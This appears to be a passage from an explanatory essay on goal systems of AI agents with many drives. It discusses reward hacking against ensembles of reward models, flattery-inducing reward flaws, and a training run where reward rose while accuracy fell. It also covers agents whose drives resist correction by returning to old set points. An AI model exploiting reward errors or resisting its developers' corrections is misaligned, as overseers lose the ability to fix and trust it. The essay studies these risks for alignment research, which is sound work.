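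A richer set of drives does help in milder cases. If there are ten attributes like those in the example and none can fall below zero, an agent that counts only one of them reaches a true value of 10 out of a possible 31.6. An agent that counts nine reaches 30. This works because a neglected attribute can't fall below zero and the others can make up for it, though people who think value is fragile would deny that the others can do so.

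An agent with a drive for everything people value can still serve them poorly if it weighs those drives wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that care about all the right attributes but trade them off differently from people. In one example, people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b. How much this matters depends on which combinations of a and b are possible. If a + b can't exceed 10, the agent puts everything into b, which people value at 10 out of a possible 20. If a² + b² can't exceed 100, the agent chooses a mixture that people value at 17.9 out of a possible 22.4.

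Cross and colleagues prove that if no attribute of an outcome can rise unless another falls, some agent that cares about every attribute would choose that outcome, however little people value it. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

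### Searching for the flaw

The comparison with a meadow is weakest when an agent optimises hard. Weather would make every grass fail at once only by chance, but an agent that compares many options picks the one with the highest score, and a score can be high because of the drives' errors as well as real worth.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on this effect for groups of AI judges. Suppose an agent chooses among K options, and extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true worth by at most √(2V ln K), where V is the variance of the average error. This formula allows a rough comparison between an agent with one drive and agents with ten:

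| Agent | Number of options at which the limit is the same |
|---|---|
| one drive | 32 |
| ten drives, errors correlated at 0.5 | about 545 |
| ten drives, uncorrelated errors | about 10¹⁵ |

Ten drives with independent errors could therefore withstand an enormous amount of search. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the agent can consider only about 17 times as many options before the limit is as high as for one drive.

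Researchers have studied this problem mainly with *reward models*, networks that predict which answers people prefer and whose scores developers use to train language models. Each reward model is an imperfect proxy, so a group of them resembles a set of drives, although reward models are outside the agent they score. According to Afrin and Shihab, early studies by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) showed that averaging several reward models often reduced how much language models exploited their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more benefit when the reward models already differed before reward training. But language models could still exploit faults that all the reward models shared.

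*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both findings. It proves that as a developer averages more reward models from the same source, the trained language model approaches the one that the source's average reward would produce. The result is ideal if that average is correct, but if the reward models share a bias, adding more of them leads to a language model with that bias.

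Their equations also show how harder optimisation cancels dilution. Let β again be the weight of the penalty for departing from a model's original behaviour, so that a lower β means harder optimisation. If the reward overrates an answer by N, training makes that answer e^(N/β) times as likely, relative to an equally good answer that the reward scores correctly. Suppose one of ten reward models overrates flattery by 1 and the other nine are right, so the average overrates it by 0.1. With β at 1, flattery becomes 2.7 times as likely under the faulty model alone and 1.1 times as likely under the average. If β falls to 0.1, flattery becomes 2.7 times as likely under the average too, so weakening the penalty tenfold cancels the whole benefit of using ten reward models.

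*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this kind of failure in training. The study trained a small model to solve maths problems, using the average judgment of four models, including the one in training, as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

In a test by Afrin and Shihab, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging their scores selected a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did. The average selected a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average, including using only the lowest score. The answers came from a very weak model, which solved about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the size of the benefit may be different for stronger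 models.

An agent can't detect shared errors just by checking whether its drives agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores look the same whether an option is better by some amount or every judge overrates it by that amount. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the maths.

More drives also mean more chances for a flaw. If each drive independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious loophole, an agent with ten drives has a 65% chance of having at least one, and an agent with fifty has a 99.5% chance. Each drive counts for less in the larger agent, but an unbounded drive can still outweigh the others if the agent exploits it far enough. A satiable drive limits how much the agent can gain from a loophole.

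The protection also weakens if one drive comes to dominate, as can happen under strong competition. Suppose ten drives have uncorrelated errors, each with variance v, but one drive has 55% of the influence and the others have 5% each. The variance of the combined error is then about 0.33v, compared with 0.10v if all ten had equal influence, so the ten drives protect only about as well as three equal ones. The dominant drive may well be the badly specified one, because if the training reward has a flaw, a drive that exploits it earns more reward than the others and gains influence faster.

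### Removing a bad drive

If the other drives can't fully contain a badly specified one, the developer will want to remove it. Muraven warns that changing or removing a goal after training is "likely to result in catastrophic failure", because behaviour depends on how all the goals interact. Muraven mentions this while listing the design's strengths, because it makes the agent highly resistant to change, but it is a serious drawback for a developer who has found a mistake.

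A small example shows how removal could go wrong. Suppose an assistant has a badly specified drive for praise, along with curiosity and caution:

| Effect on | of curiosity | of caution | of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| curiosity | −1 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| caution | −1.2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| praise | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Exploring produces lively answers that win praise and strengthen the praise drive, while caution produces dull ones. A stronger praise drive makes the assistant explore less and check more, to avoid embarrassing mistakes. With all three drives, the eigenvalues are −2.2 and −0.4 ± 0.37i, so the assistant is stable. Without the praise drive, curiosity and caution suppress each other more strongly than they limit themselves, and the largest eigenvalue is +0.2. Any imbalance between them then doubles about every 3.5 units of time. The praise drive makes the assistant flatter people, but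 it also keeps curiosity and caution in balance.

There is no reason to think this is typical, and Muraven offers no evidence that removing a drive would usually be catastrophic. Under May's criterion, removing one drive from a stable random system moves the rest slightly further from the stability limit. Removing a drive is most dangerous when it was the only check on something. A developer could look for such cases by switching off each drive in a copy of the agent before changing the original.

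A locally stable agent can also resist correction without malfunctioning. If a developer spends a week weakening the drive for praise but leaves in place whatever sets its usual level, the drive will recover. A lasting correction has to change that level, for example by giving the drive a new set point or changing the reward that maintains it. Menon and colleagues raised a similar concern about models that resist drift.

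The remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose for attributes missing from an objective depends on a person correcting the agent. The person regularly gives it a new objective, made up of the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the example of recommended content, these are revenue and quality at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, shifting resources between them no longer helps, so the person stops the agent at a true value of 20, before that value falls to 14.1.

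Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method keeps improving the outcome as long as the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too fast for the person to respond. The agent must also accept each new objective and not interfere with the person's ability to change it. An agent whose drives pull it back towards an old balance might not meet that condition, even if each drive is harmless.

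It may be possible to make a goal system both stable and correctable. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe a theory that sexual reproduction keeps genes modular. Each generation shuffles the genes, so no gene can depend on another particular gene being present. By analogy, a developer could switch off drives at random during training, so that the agent learns to stay balanced without any one of them. The developer could later remove a bad drive with less risk.

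Nobody is known to have tried this on an agent's drives. It would require some redundancy, because at least two drives would have to provide each necessary check. Those drives would also have to make different mistakes, which is hard if they learn from the same data.
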